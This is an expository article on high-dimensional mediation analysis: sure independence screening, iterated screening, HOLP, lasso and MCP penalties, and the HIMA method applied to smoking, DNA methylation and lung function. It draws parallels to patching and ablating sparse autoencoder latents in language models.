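# Sure independence screening and penalised regression for finding mediators, and their use on the internal features of trained models

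## What it means to mediate, in a study and inside a model

Mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how a cause produces its effect. It divides the effect of one variable, the exposure, on another, the outcome, into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, use an example from the statistician William Cochran in which certain soil fumigants increase the yield of oats. The fumigants may do so by reducing the eelworms that attack the crop, or in some other way, and an agronomist who knows only that the yield went up cannot tell which.

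With one suspected mediator, two regressions are enough to estimate how much of an effect passes through it. In genetics and neighbouring fields, there may be hundreds of thousands of candidate mediators and only a few thousand people, so statisticians usually shorten the list first. They rank the candidates one at a time by the strength of their association with the outcome, which is called sure independence screening. They then fit a regression that penalises large coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero, and test the candidates that remain. Researchers who study the insides of language models face a similar problem because a model has many internal parts, and few of them may matter for a given behaviour.

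### The two equations

Write X for the exposure, M for the mediator and Y for the outcome. The standard linear model is

M = a + αX + e₁

Y = b + γX + βM + e₂

where a and b are constants and the errors e₁ and e₂ stand for everything else that moves M and Y. The coefficient α is the change in the mediator when the exposure rises by one unit. β is the change in the outcome when the mediator rises by one unit and the exposure stays where it is. γ is the change in the outcome when the exposure rises and the mediator stays where it is, which makes it the direct effect. Putting the equation for M into the equation for Y gives

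Y = (b + βa) + (γ + αβ)X + (βe₁ + e₂)

The total effect of the exposure is therefore γ + αβ, where αβ is the indirect effect, the part that passes through the mediator.

Suppose α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.5. One more unit of exposure raises the mediator by 0.3, which adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the outcome. The direct effect adds 0.5, so the total effect is 0.56, and the mediator accounts for about 11% of it. If the direct effect were −0.06, the total effect would be zero, but the effect through the mediator would still be 0.06. Baron and Kenny, whose 1986 paper made the method popular in the social sciences, told researchers to begin by confirming that exposure and outcome are related. Statisticians now accept that mediation can occur without a total effect, as Schuler, Coffman and colleagues point out in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (2024).

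With many candidates, each mediator Mⱼ has its own αⱼ, and a single outcome equation contains all the mediators, each with its own βⱼ. The indirect effect through the whole set is the sum of the products αⱼβⱼ. Clark-Boucher, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for mediation analysis with high-dimensional DNA methylation data*, warn that when some mediators influence others, each product is generally not the effect that passes through that one mediator. In a chain where X changes M₁, M₁ changes M₂, and only M₂ acts on Y, β₁ is zero in the joint equation. The product for M₁ is therefore zero, although the whole indirect effect passes through M₁.

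### When the product is a causal effect

Regression coefficients describe associations. The product αβ is a causal effect only if the variables are free of the kinds of confounding that Schuler and colleagues list for the single-mediator case. No unmeasured variable may influence any two of the exposure, the mediator and the outcome. The exposure also must not affect another variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome, even if that variable is measured.

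Researchers who randomly assign the exposure can rule out hidden causes of it, but they have not assigned the mediator. Imai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment that Nelson, Clawson and Oxley published in 1997. The experimenters randomly assigned 136 students to watch one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio, one presenting it as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public-order version rated public order as more important and were on average less tolerant of the Klan, though the estimate for tolerance was imprecise. The experimenters hypothesised that the newscast changed tolerance by changing attitudes to free speech and public order. But a student's political ideology could affect both concern for order and sympathy for the Klan, whichever newscast the student watched, in which case the association between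 attitude and tolerance would partly reflect ideology.

A small calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose the mediator has no effect on the outcome whatever. The exposure, assigned at random, raises M by 0.3 and Y by 0.56, and a hidden variable U also feeds both:

M = 0.3X + U + e₁

Y = 0.56X + 0.4U + e₂

Suppose U and e₁ are independent and have equal variance. When M is one unit higher than X would predict, half of that unit comes from U on average, and half a unit of U adds 0.2 to Y. Regressing Y on X and M in a large sample therefore gives a coefficient of 0.2 on M and 0.5 on X. These estimates match the earlier example and imply the same indirect effect of 0.06, although the true indirect effect is zero.

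If all the variables follow normal distributions, the two situations can produce identical data, and collecting more data will not distinguish them. This is why, as Schuler and colleagues stress, researchers cannot test the assumptions about unmeasured confounding from the data. Instead, they usually run a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the result. An experiment on the mediator itself would distinguish the two situations, because forcing M up by one unit raises Y by 0.2 in the first and does not change Y in the second.

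### The same roles inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. In between, a stack of layers repeatedly turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats every component on the way from input to output as a possible mediator. The exposure is whatever the investigator changes at the start, such as a word in the prompt or the data used for fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a smaller collection of examples).

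| Role | Study of people | Change of prompt | Change of fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (X) | Body mass index | "The key" becomes "The keys" | The original model becomes the fine-tuned one |
| Mediator (M) | A chemical mark at one site on the DNA | An activation | The same activation, on the same prompt |
| Outcome (Y) | Fasting blood glucose | Probability of "is" minus probability of "are" | Probability of a harmful answer |

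In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues measured which parts of a language model carry gender bias, and did much to popularise this approach. Their mediators were neurons and attention heads. A neuron, in this literature, is a single number in a layer's list of activations. An attention head is a component that moves information from one token position to another and outputs a list of numbers. Both are parts of the model's architecture, so an investigator can count them and examine them one by one.

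Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. It would do this by giving each concept a direction, a weighted combination of neurons, and letting the directions overlap.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover such directions. An SAE is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. Its encoder converts an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers, the latents, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Its decoder then rebuilds h by adding up fixed directions, one per latent, each multiplied by the value of its latent. Training minimises

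‖h − decoder(encoder(h))‖² + λ‖encoder(h)‖₁

where the first term is the error of the reconstruction and the second, weighted by λ, is a charge on the total size of the latents that pushes most of them to zero. The latents that result often correspond to something recognisable, such as a specific word or a grammatical pattern. But this formula contains no reference to the model's answers. An SAE can therefore produce a latent that neatly tracks a concept and has no influence on what the model writes, which is why Mueller and colleagues class SAEs as a correlational method and recommend intervening on the latents afterwards.

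### Observing a candidate and intervening on it

An investigator can study a latent the way an epidemiologist studies a blood marker, by running the model on many prompts, recording the latent and the output each time, and checking whether they vary together. Hidden common causes are a severe problem here too. An activation in a late layer depends on activations in earlier layers and at other token positions. Those earlier activations change with the prompt, and many of them also affect the output by other routes. The assumption that no variable changed by the exposure affects both the mediator and the outcome therefore almost always fails in a language model.

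The alternative is to overwrite the activation while the model runs, let the later layers compute as usual, and read the new output. Researchers do this in three main ways. Ablation removes a candidate's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. The average is often safer, since the component may never be zero in normal use. Patching replaces the activation with its value from another prompt. Steering adds a chosen direction, such as the decoder direction of one latent, at a chosen strength.

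Patching corresponds exactly to measuring an indirect effect in mediation theory. In a grammar example from Mueller and colleagues, the investigator runs the model on "The key" and on "The keys" and records one neuron's value each time. The investigator then runs "The key" again, but sets the neuron to the value it had for "The keys". If the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are" was 0.6 in the first run (an invented figure) and is 0.4 in the third, the neuron's indirect effect is −0.2.

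Imai and colleagues define the indirect effect for a person in the same way, as the change in outcome when the exposure stays fixed and the mediator takes the value it would have had under the other exposure. Nobody can observe that combination in a person, because a student can't watch one newscast and form the attitudes that the other would have produced. Researchers therefore need the confounding assumptions described earlier to estimate the effect indirectly, whereas in a language model they can measure it with one extra run.

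The two prompts must be written carefully so that they differ only in the respect under study, and the result is established only for that pair until someone repeats it on others. In the linear model, the indirect effect is 0.06 whether one holds the exposure at its low or its high value, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. A network is not linear, so moving the neuron's value from "The keys" into "The key" may change the output a good deal while the reverse swap changes it little. A direct and an indirect effect that both start from the same prompt also need not add up to the total.

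Candidates can also rank differently under observation and intervention. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write that in the usual practice with SAEs, "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional". In one example, Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, is given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical importance score computed from observed activations selected 39 latents for this kind of task. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, though it altered the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues selected this case afterwards as an illustration, so it shows that such reversals happen, but not how often.

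### The size of the search

Intervening on every candidate mediator is impractical when there are very many of them. Lin (2026), in *Benchmarking high-dimensional mediation methods in epigenome-wide studies*, used data from 2,366 people to look for mediators between body mass index and fasting glucose. The candidates were about 860,000 methylation sites, places on the DNA where a small chemical group can attach and affect the activity of genes. That is over 360 candidates per person, and ordinary regression has no unique solution when the candidates outnumber the observations. Testing each site separately avoids this problem, but at the customary 5% threshold, 860,000 sites with no relation to glucose would yield around 43,000 false positives.

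The numbers are also large in small language models. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, worked with Pythia-70M, a model of 70 million parameters. The SAE for one of its layers has 32,768 latents. Observations are easy to get, because anyone can run the model on more text, but computation is limited. Ablating every latent separately on a thousand prompts would take about 33 million runs for one layer, and ablating pairs or larger groups would take too many to be feasible. Gradients need far fewer runs, since one backward pass per prompt gives an estimate of how much a small change to each activation would change the output, though the estimate can be poor for large changes.

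So investigators of language models also have reason to rank candidates with little computation and keep a short list, but their reason differs from the geneticist's. Statisticians designed the sequence of screening, penalised regression and testing for people who have too few observations and cannot intervene on the mediators. Someone with a trained model can collect as many observations as the budget allows and change any activation, but usually does not know the causal graph, that is, which latents influence which others on the way to the answer. It is an open question which parts of the statistical procedure remain useful under those conditions, and whether the list it produces contains the latents that mediate the model's behaviour.

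## Screening simulated data one variable at a time

Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, gave the ranking step its name and proved that, under certain conditions, it almost never discards a variable that matters. Their setting is simpler than mediation because it has no exposure. There is one outcome Y and a long list of p candidates, measured on n people or other units, and the model is

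Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₚXₚ + ε

where ε is noise and most of the β are zero. An X with a subscript is a candidate here, and not the exposure. Each β has the same meaning as in the outcome equation for mediators, and a candidate is relevant if its β is not zero.

Most of the evidence below comes from simulated data. The researchers choose the coefficients, so they know which candidates the method should keep and can count how often it drops one of them.

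### Ranking by correlation

Sure independence screening (SIS) starts by rescaling every candidate to have mean zero and standard deviation one, so that units of measurement do not affect the ranking. It then multiplies each candidate's values by the outcome's values and adds up the products:

ωⱼ = X₁ⱼY₁ + X₂ⱼY₂ + … + XₙⱼYₙ

This score is proportional to the sample correlation between candidate j and the outcome. The researcher ranks the candidates by the absolute value of ω and keeps the top d. Fan and Lv suggest d = n − 1 or d = n/log n, where log is the natural logarithm. "Independence" in the method's name means that each candidate is scored separately, though the candidates themselves may be correlated.

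Screening takes about n multiplications per candidate, or np in total. For Lin's 2,366 people and 860,000 methylation sites, that is about two billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in seconds. Trying every set of five sites would take about 4 × 10²⁷ regressions.

Irrelevant candidates also correlate with the outcome by chance, and the largest of these correlations grows with the number of candidates. With 60 observations, the strongest sample correlation is typically about 0.42 among 1,000 candidates unrelated to the outcome, and about 0.47 among 5,000. A relevant candidate with a weaker sample correlation than this ranks below at least one irrelevant candidate.

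### The theorem and its conditions

Fan and Lv's main theorem is about the probability that the list of d survivors contains every relevant candidate. Under four conditions, and with a long enough list, this probability is

1 − O(exp(−C n^(1−2κ) / log n))

where C is a positive constant and κ describes how weak the weakest relevant candidate is. In words, the risk of losing even one relevant candidate falls almost exponentially as the sample grows. This is the sure screening property.

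One condition requires that the number of candidates, p, exceed the number of observations, n, and that log p grow no faster than n raised to some power smaller than 1 − 2κ. The number of candidates can therefore grow almost exponentially with the sample size.

Another condition is that the noise must be normal and the candidates, after a linear transformation that removes their correlations, must have a joint distribution that looks the same from every direction. A technical requirement also limits the extreme values of the data matrix. Jointly normal candidates meet these requirements, but variables that are zero most of the time, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder, do not.

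The condition on signal strength requires every non-zero β to be at least of order n^(−κ), so a larger κ allows weaker effects. It also requires every relevant candidate to have a covariance with the outcome that is not too small relative to its β. This second requirement fails if a candidate affects the outcome jointly with others but is uncorrelated with it on its own. There is no simple way to check for this in the data, because such a candidate looks the same as an irrelevant one when variables are examined one at a time.

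Finally, the candidates must not be too strongly correlated with one another. Fan and Lv measure this by the largest eigenvalue of the candidates' correlation matrix, which is the largest variance that any weighted sum of the candidates can have when the squared weights add up to one. This eigenvalue must grow no faster than n^τ. It is 1 if the candidates are uncorrelated. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + (p − 1)/2, or 500.5 for 1,000 candidates. The condition then fails, because the eigenvalue grows in proportion to p, which grows faster than n.

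The theorem also requires 2κ + τ < 1. In the proof, the covariance between a relevant candidate and the outcome is at least of order n^(−κ). Summing over n observations gives a score of order n^(1−κ), while the noise contributes only about n^(1/2). The signal is therefore larger than the noise when κ is below one half.

The next step is to count how many candidates could score as high as the weakest relevant one. Fan and Lv show that the squares of all p scores add up to at most the order of n^(1+τ)p. Each candidate that matches the weakest relevant one uses up at least n^(2−2κ) of that total. The number of such candidates is therefore at most of the order

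n^(1+τ)p / n^(2−2κ) = p / n^(1−2κ−τ)

So the researcher can safely discard all but a small fraction of the candidates. The same argument then applies to the survivors, whose squared scores have a smaller total because there are fewer of them. Each pass shrinks the list by nearly the same factor. When about n candidates remain, one last pass divides that number by about n^(1−2κ−τ), leaving about n^(2κ+τ). Since no score depends on the other candidates, a single cut gives the same list as all these passes.

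The list must therefore be longer than the order of n^(2κ+τ) for the guarantee to hold. A shorter list may still contain everything relevant, but the proof does not cover it. Weak effects and strong collinearity both require longer lists. If the sample is four times as large, the list must be twice as long when κ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, and about three and a half times as long when κ = τ = 0.3. The rule d = n/log n always suffices once n is large enough, because n/log n eventually exceeds any power of n below one.

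The theorem's guarantee holds only for large enough samples, and how large depends on constants that nobody knows for a given data set. A researcher with 200 observations therefore cannot use it to check whether keeping 37 variables is enough.

### How long a list to keep

Fan and Lv tested screening on simulated data. In the easier of two designs, the candidates were independent and normally distributed, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1.5. One setting had 200 observations and 1,000 candidates, 8 of them relevant. The other had 800 observations and 20,000 candidates, 18 of them relevant. For each of 500 simulated data sets, they recorded how long the list had to be to include every relevant candidate. With high probability, a list of about 50 candidates was enough in the smaller setting, and about 500 in the larger.

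The 8 strong variables need 50 places because many irrelevant candidates can rank above the weakest of them by chance. The coefficients in the smaller setting were all at least 1.5 in size, and a coefficient of 1.5 corresponds to a correlation with the outcome of about 0.22. With 200 observations, sample correlations vary around their true values with a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the weakest relevant candidate has a sample correlation of 0.15, about one standard deviation below 0.22, about 34 of the 992 irrelevant candidates will rank above it.

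Fan and Lv conclude that n/log n is a safe list length in both settings. The formula gives 37 and 119 candidates, fewer than the 50 and 500 they offer as examples. The difference is large in the second setting, and a researcher who cares most about avoiding misses would do better to take the longer list. Fan and Lv departed from the rule themselves in their second design, where the candidates were correlated, and kept 56 candidates instead of 37 when n was 200.

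The theorem covers only whether screening misses relevant candidates, and doesn't limit how many irrelevant ones it keeps. If 8 candidates are relevant, a list of 37 contains at least 29 irrelevant ones. If 18 are relevant, a list of 500 contains at least 482 irrelevant ones, or 96%. Being on the list is therefore weak evidence that a candidate matters.

This is why Fan and Lv follow the screen with a penalised regression, which considers the survivors jointly. In the smaller setting, the best of their combinations reduced the 37 survivors to a median of 15. The lasso, a widely used penalised regression, kept a median of 62.5 when applied to all 1,000 candidates at once, and its coefficient estimates were less accurate. But a model of 15 variables still includes at least 7 false ones when only 8 are real. In the larger setting, the median was 37 variables, while only 18 candidates were relevant.

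The suggested values of d keep the list shorter than the sample, but this limit has little effect when observations are easy to collect, as they are with a language model. If each prompt counts as one observation, n/log n exceeds the number of latents in the 32,768-latent autoencoder for one layer of Pythia-70M after about 425,000 prompts, and the rule then removes nothing. The investigator would have to choose the length of the list another way, most naturally by the number of interventions they can run.

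### A relevant variable with no correlation

Longer lists protect against bad luck, but they are of little help when a relevant candidate has no correlation with the outcome to begin with. Fan and Lv constructed such a case:

Y = 5X₁ + 5X₂ + 5X₃ − 15√ρ X₄ + ε

All the candidates have a standard deviation of one. X₄ has a correlation of √ρ with every other candidate, and the others have a correlation of ρ with one another. The covariance between X₄ and the outcome is then

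5√ρ + 5√ρ + 5√ρ − 15√ρ = 0

With ρ = 0.5, the coefficient of X₄ is about −10.6, twice the size of any other, but this negative effect exactly cancels the positive association X₄ gets from its correlation with X₁, X₂ and X₃.

| Candidates | Method | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | SIS | 2.5% | 49% | 74% |
| 100 | Lasso | 0% | 36% | 91.5% |
| 100 | Iterated SIS | 100% | 100% | 100% |
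| 1,000 | SIS | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | Lasso | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | Iterated SIS | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table gives the share of 200 simulated data sets, with ρ = 0.5, in which each method's list included all four relevant candidates. Every method kept n − 1 candidates. SIS does moderately well with 100 candidates and 70 observations, but only because it keeps 69 of the 100. With 1,000 candidates, its list never includes all four.

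One might expect X₄ to survive by luck about 7% of the time when SIS keeps 69 of 1,000 candidates. It does worse than that because of the way the candidates are related. Each of the others behaves like a mixture of X₄ and something of its own:

Xₖ = √ρ X₄ + √(1−ρ) Zₖ

where the Zₖ are independent of X₄ and of one another. If X₄ happens to correlate with the outcome in some sample, all the other candidates share in that luck, and many of them overtake it. For X₄ to reach the top 69, its chance correlation would have to be more than three and a half times the usual size, which happens in fewer than one data set in a thousand.

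Putting this mixture into the equation for the outcome gives Y = 5√(1−ρ)(Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃) + ε. X₄ has dropped out, so the outcome is independent of it. Whether SIS has made a mistake depends on the causal graph. If X₄ causes the other candidates, raising X₄ and letting the others respond would leave the outcome unchanged, because the direct effect and the effects through X₁, X₂ and X₃ cancel. If a common cause drives all the candidates instead, raising X₄ alone by one unit would lower the outcome by 10.6. Both causal graphs produce the same observed data.

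Losing such a variable can make even prediction much less accurate. *Ultrahigh dimensional variable selection* (Fan, Samworth and Wu, 2008) gives a version with a yes-or-no outcome. The best possible classifier using all four relevant variables is wrong 10.7% of the time, compared with 34.4% for the best one using only X₁, X₂ and X₃. In a more extreme version with 60 relevant variables, dropping the hidden one raises the error from 9.8% to 46.1%, which is close to guessing.

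SIS can also rank irrelevant candidates too high. In a review of the field, Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, give the example

Y = ρX₀ + X₁ + … + X_J + ε

where X₀ is independent of all the other candidates, and those have a correlation of ρ with one another. An irrelevant candidate picks up a covariance of ρ from each of the J relevant ones it moves with, or Jρ in total. X₀ has a covariance of only ρ. With J = 10, every irrelevant candidate has ten times the correlation of X₀, which comes last in the ranking.

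Collinearity does not always do this much damage. In another of the 2008 simulations, the outcome was 5X₁ + 5X₂ + 5X₃ plus noise, and every pair of the 1,000 candidates had a correlation of 0.9, which badly violates the collinearity condition. With 70 observations, SIS still kept all three relevant candidates in 97% of the data sets. The conditions are therefore sufficient for SIS to work, but not necessary.

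### Screening again on what remains unexplained

Fan and Lv's remedy for hidden variables is to screen repeatedly, each time against the part of the outcome that the variables already chosen cannot explain. Their original iterated SIS works as follows:

1. Rank all the candidates by correlation with the outcome and keep the top n/log n.
2. Run a penalised regression on these and keep the candidates with non-zero coefficients.
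3. Regress the outcome on the chosen candidates and compute the residuals, the differences between the observed and the fitted values.
4. Rank the remaining candidates by their correlation with the residuals, run a penalised regression on the top of that list, and add the candidates it selects to those already chosen.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the chosen set reaches the intended size, which must be below n.

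In the example with ρ = 0.5, suppose that the first round has selected X₁, X₂ and X₃. In a large sample, X₄ then has a correlation of about −0.49 with the residuals, although its correlation with the outcome was zero. The correlations of the irrelevant candidates also grow in magnitude, because these candidates are correlated with X₄, but they reach only about −0.35, so X₄ moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

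The margin is not very wide, and Fan and colleagues improved the method. They refit the regression with all the chosen variables plus one remaining candidate at a time, and rank the candidates by how much each improves the fit rather than by its correlation with the residuals. This amounts to comparing the residuals with the part of each candidate that the chosen variables cannot predict. In the same example, the correlation for X₄ becomes about −0.98, against −0.44 for an irrelevant candidate. The new version also reruns the penalised regression on the old and new selections together, so it can drop a variable selected by mistake in an early round.

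The two versions differ noticeably on a harder problem, in which Fan and Lv added a fifth relevant variable with a coefficient of only 1. They reported that the original method always found all five. Fan and colleagues repeated the test with 70 observations and a limit of 35 selected variables. The original method found all five in 36 of 100 data sets, and the new one in 91. With 100 observations and a limit of 50, the figures were 72 and 97. Fan and Lv's perfect scores came from lists of n − 1 variables, or 69 for 70 observations, and the longer lists probably account for much of the difference between their results and the later ones for the original method.

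On the yes-or-no problem with four relevant variables, 1,000 candidates and 400 observations, the new version included all four relevant variables in every one of 100 data sets, and its final models had a median of four variables. The lasso never included all four, although it selected a median of 91 variables.

For about a decade, the case for iterated SIS rested on simulations like these. Zhang, Jiang and Lan (2018), in *On the sure screening properties of iteratively sure independence screening algorithms*, then proved a sure screening property for it without requiring relevant candidates to correlate with the outcome on their own. They show that as long as a relevant variable is missing, each round must reduce the sum of squared residuals by at least a certain amount. The sum starts finite and cannot fall below zero, so after enough rounds no relevant variable can still be missing. Weaker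 effects mean smaller reductions, and so more rounds.

For the version that can drop variables, Zhang and colleagues prove only that the chosen set contains every relevant candidate in at least one round, which need not be the last. They also assume that no small group of candidates is too collinear. The eigenvalues for every such group must stay between two fixed limits, even as the permitted group size grows with the sample. In Fan and Lv's example, all pairs have a correlation of at least 0.5, so the largest eigenvalue grows with the size of the group. The assumption therefore fails, and the theorem does not explain this example, the most striking of the simulated successes.

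Another approach takes the correlations among candidates into account in a single step. Fan and Lv point out that SIS is an extreme case of ridge regression, which charges for the sum of the squared coefficients:

(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X is the table of candidates, with one row per observation, y is the list of outcomes, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the size of the charge. As λ becomes very large, the ranking of the coefficients becomes the ranking by correlation. Fan and Lv preferred this end of the scale because it gives the least noisy estimates. As λ approaches zero, the estimate instead approaches

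Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

which, when p exceeds n and the rows of X are linearly independent, is the smallest set of coefficients that fits the data exactly. Wang and Leng (2016) proposed ranking candidates by these coefficients, a method known as high-dimensional ordinary least squares projection, or HOLP. The matrix in the middle adjusts for how the candidates vary together, so a relevant candidate can score well even if its own correlation with the outcome is zero, and Wang and Leng proved sure screening without the condition on marginal correlations. Building that matrix takes about n²p multiplications, n times as many as SIS, which is still manageable for a few thousand observations.

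### Limiting the false selections

These methods all aim to avoid missing relevant candidates, but statisticians have also tried to limit how many irrelevant ones get through. Fan and Song, whose result Fan and Lv describe in their review, keep every candidate whose one-variable regression coefficient exceeds a threshold, instead of fixing the length of the list in advance. With a threshold of order n^(−κ), the number of survivors is at most of order n^(2κ) times the largest eigenvalue of the candidates' covariance matrix. If that eigenvalue grows like n^τ, the bound is of order n^(2κ+τ), as in the 2008 proof. The result covers continuous, yes-or-no and count outcomes. It limits the total number of survivors but doesn't establish what share of them is irrelevant.

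Fan and colleagues attack the false selections directly by splitting the data. They divide the observations at random into two halves, run SIS on each half, and keep only the candidates that appear on both lists. A relevant candidate should make both lists, while an irrelevant one has to be lucky twice. If s candidates are relevant and each list has d places, the probability that at least r irrelevant candidates survive is at most

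(1/r!) × (d² / (p − s))^r

provided that d² is no larger than p − s. For 860,000 candidates and lists of 304, which is n/log n for 2,366 people, the probability of even one false survivor is at most about 11%. Unusually, the bound improves as the number of irrelevant candidates grows, because any particular one becomes less likely to appear twice.

The bound assumes that the irrelevant candidates are interchangeable, so that each is equally likely to pass the screen. This is plausible in a simulation, but in real data some irrelevant candidates are closely correlated with relevant ones, and that correlation will tend to put them on the lists from both halves of the data. Splitting the data removes candidates that passed by chance, but it removes few whose association with the outcome is real, though indirect.

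Splitting the data also causes more misses, since each half has fewer observations. In a simulation with a yes-or-no outcome, 400 observations, 1,000 independent candidates and 6 relevant ones, ordinary SIS with a list of 16 kept all six in 99 of 100 data sets. The split version kept all six in 84, even though its lists had 66 candidates each. A less strict variant, which lengthens the two lists until their overlap reaches the intended size, kept all six in 91.

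With real data nobody knows which candidates are relevant, so researchers often judge a selection by how well it predicts. Fan and colleagues used gene activity at 10,707 probe sites to predict whether children with neuroblastoma, a cancer of the nervous system, would survive three years without a further event such as a relapse. SIS followed by penalised regression used 5 sites and made 19 errors on 114 test cases. The iterated version used 23 sites and made 22 errors, as did the lasso with 57 sites. Predicting the more common outcome for every child would have produced 24 errors. These differences are too small to show which of the three lists is closest to the truth. When predicting the child's sex, for which the signal is strong, the iterated version used 2 sites and made 4 errors on 126 test cases, while the lasso used 42 sites and made 5.

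## Smoking, DNA methylation and lung function: screening joined to penalised regression

Fan and Lv's screen does not include an exposure. In 2016, a group of statisticians and epidemiologists adapted it to mediation analysis in a procedure called HIMA (high-dimensional mediation analysis). *A Selective Review of High-dimensional Mediation Analyses in DNA Methylation Studies*, a later paper by three of the group, Zhang, Hou and Liu, describes the method and its first application, to smoking and lung function. Smoking changes methylation at many sites, and it might damage the lungs partly through some of these changes.

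The data came from the Normative Aging Study, which enrolled 2,280 American men in 1963 and has followed them since. Between 1999 and 2013, researchers measured methylation in blood from 686 randomly chosen participants. Excluding men with asthma, emphysema and other lung diseases left 290 for the analysis. There were about 486,000 candidate sites, nearly 1,700 times the number of men.

The exposure was smoking in pack-years (packs a day multiplied by years of smoking). The four outcomes came from breathing tests: the volume of air a man could blow out in one second (FEV1), the volume he could blow out in a whole breath (FVC), the ratio of the two, and the flow in the middle of the breath (MMEF). The researchers adjusted for age, height and weight. They measured smoking first, then methylation, then lung function, which rules out lung function as a cause of the earlier methylation, but a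 common cause, such as dust at work, could still have affected both.

### From 486,000 sites to about 100

HIMA first fits a separate regression for each site,

Y = c + γX + βⱼMⱼ + covariates + error

and keeps the 2n/log n sites with the largest βⱼ in absolute value. For 290 men that is about 102 sites, twice as many as Fan and Lv's rule would keep.

Smoking lowers lung function, so any site that smoking changes will correlate with lung function, even if the site has no influence on the lungs. Ranking sites by plain correlation would put many such sites near the top. When this regression includes smoking, their βⱼ is zero apart from chance, provided the study measured smoking accurately.

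### The lasso and the minimax concave penalty

The second step puts the 102 survivors into one outcome equation, so that each site's coefficient takes account of the others. Ordinary regression could estimate 102 coefficients from 290 men, but very imprecisely, and none of the estimates would be exactly zero. The lasso instead minimises

(1/2n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − c − γXᵢ − Σₖ βₖMᵢₖ)² + λ Σₖ |βₖ|

where i runs over the men and k over the sites. The first term measures how badly the equation fits. The second charges λ for each unit of coefficient. It applies only to the sites, so smoking always stays in the equation.

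When a standardised site's coefficient moves slightly away from zero, the first term falls at a rate equal to the covariance between the site and the residuals, while the second rises at rate λ. If the covariance is smaller than λ, as it is for many sites, the move increases the sum of the two terms, so the coefficient stays at exactly zero.

The lasso goes on charging at the same rate however large a coefficient becomes, so it underestimates strong effects. HIMA uses the minimax concave penalty (MCP), which Cun-Hui Zhang introduced in *Nearly Unbiased Variable Selection under Minimax Concave Penalty* (2010). It replaces λ|β| with

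λ|β| − β²/(2δ) when |β| ≤ δλ

δλ²/2 when |β| > δλ

The slope of this curve, λ − |β|/δ, is the rate at which the penalty grows with the size of the coefficient. It starts at λ, as in the lasso, falls steadily as the coefficient grows, and reaches zero when |β| = δλ. Beyond that point the penalty stays constant. According to Lin, the HIMA software by default fixes δ at 3 and chooses λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the equation on part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest.

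For a single standardised site, with λ = 0.1 and δ = 3, the estimates are as follows.

| Unpenalised coefficient | Lasso | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Both methods remove the weakest coefficient. The lasso subtracts 0.1 from all the others, while MCP leaves the two largest unchanged. Because MCP's penalty curve flattens out, the quantity it minimises can have several local minima when sites are correlated, and the software may stop at one that is not the lowest. The lasso has no local minima of this kind.

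### When penalised regression selects the right variables

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso finds exactly the relevant candidates in large samples. Regress an irrelevant candidate j on all the relevant ones, and call the coefficients θⱼₖ. The irrepresentable condition requires

|Σₖ θⱼₖ sign(βₖ)| < 1

for every irrelevant j, where sign(βₖ) is +1 or −1. If the sum exceeds 1 for some candidate, the lasso cannot be relied on to find the right set, however many observations there are.

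Suppose that M₁ and M₂ are independent, both raise the outcome, and an irrelevant M₃ has a correlation of 0.6 with each. Then θ is 0.6 for both, and the sum is 1.2. The lasso shrinks the coefficients of M₁ and M₂ by λ each, which leaves λM₁ + λM₂ in the residuals. The covariance of M₃ with this term is 1.2λ, which exceeds the penalty of λ, so the lasso selects M₃. If M₁ raised the outcome and M₂ lowered it, their contributions to the covariance would cancel and the lasso would leave M₃ out.

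MCP avoids this error if the effects of M₁ and M₂ are larger than δλ, because it then doesn't shrink them and leaves no part of them in the residuals for M₃ to explain. Cun-Hui Zhang proved that MCP can select the right variables with probability tending to one without the irrepresentable condition, provided the relevant coefficients are large enough and small groups of candidates are not too collinear. MCP still shrinks weak effects, which can lead it to select false variables.

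Methylation sites are often strongly correlated. In a later analysis of smoking and lung function, *HIMA2* (Perera, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an average absolute correlation of 0.25 among the sites that passed the screen, and a maximum of 0.93. Zhao and Yu show that the irrepresentable condition holds whenever every correlation is below 1/(2s − 1), where s is the number of relevant candidates. With five relevant sites, the limit is 0.11. The condition can hold above this limit, but checking it requires knowing which sites are relevant.

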